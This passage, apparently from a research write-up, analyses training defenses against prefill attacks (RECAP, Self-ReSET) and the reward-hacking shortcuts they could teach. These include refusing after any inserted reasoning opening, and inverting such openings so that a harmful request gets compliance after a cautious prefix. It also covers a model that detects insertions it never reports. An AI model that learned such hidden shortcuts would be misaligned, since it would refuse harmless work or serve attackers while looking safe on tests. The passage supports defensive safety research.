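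### Flawed prefixes on harmful requests only

A developer concerned mainly with attacks might add flawed prefixes only to harmful requests during training. The model could then earn full reward by refusing every request that came with a prefix. RECAP also adds prefixes to harmless requests to prevent this.

Models trained this way score well on XSTest, but they could still have learned the shortcut, because that test has no prefixes. A model that had learned it would refuse a harmless request when a developer opened the reasoning with an ordinary sentence, as in the example about adding 1 and 1.

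To use the shortcut, a model has to tell inserted text from its own. The distilled models that Peng and colleagues trained may not be good at this, because most open-weight models rarely reported inserted text. But a model that rarely reports insertions may still be able to distinguish them. Gemma 3 27B flagged almost none of the ordinary insertions but 95.7% of those rewritten in exaggerated baby talk. Reinforcement learning could also reward a model for using a difference that it never reports, especially if every prefix has the same source and style.

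A model can still learn one shortcut when flawed prefixes are put on both kinds of request, as in RECAP. The table assumes that the model can always recognise an inserted opening and that it judges the request normally when there is none.

| Prefixes in the training data | Shortcut that earns full reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, on harmful requests only | Refuse after any inserted opening |
| Flawed, on harmful and harmless requests | Do the opposite of any inserted opening |
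| The same, plus some sound openings on both | Neither of these |

A model that had learned to do the opposite of what a prefilled opening suggests would be safe against attackers, but it would fail its developer badly by complying with a harmful request after a cautious opening. The rewards could allow a model to learn this, but it may not happen. The simplest check is to give a RECAP-trained model safe openings on harmful requests and see whether its safety score falls.

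Self-ReSET uses the model's own failures as prefixes, which removes most of the difference in style that both shortcuts depend on. Adding some safe prefixes would also help. They worked badly as a replacement for unsafe ones, but a small number added to the unsafe ones would do little harm while the model handled them well. If the model started doing the opposite of what a prefix suggested, it would begin to fail on the safe ones, and those failures would provide a training signal. The safe prefixes would have to be in the data from the start, because once the model did the opposite every time, all 16 rollouts would fail and RECAP would discard the group.
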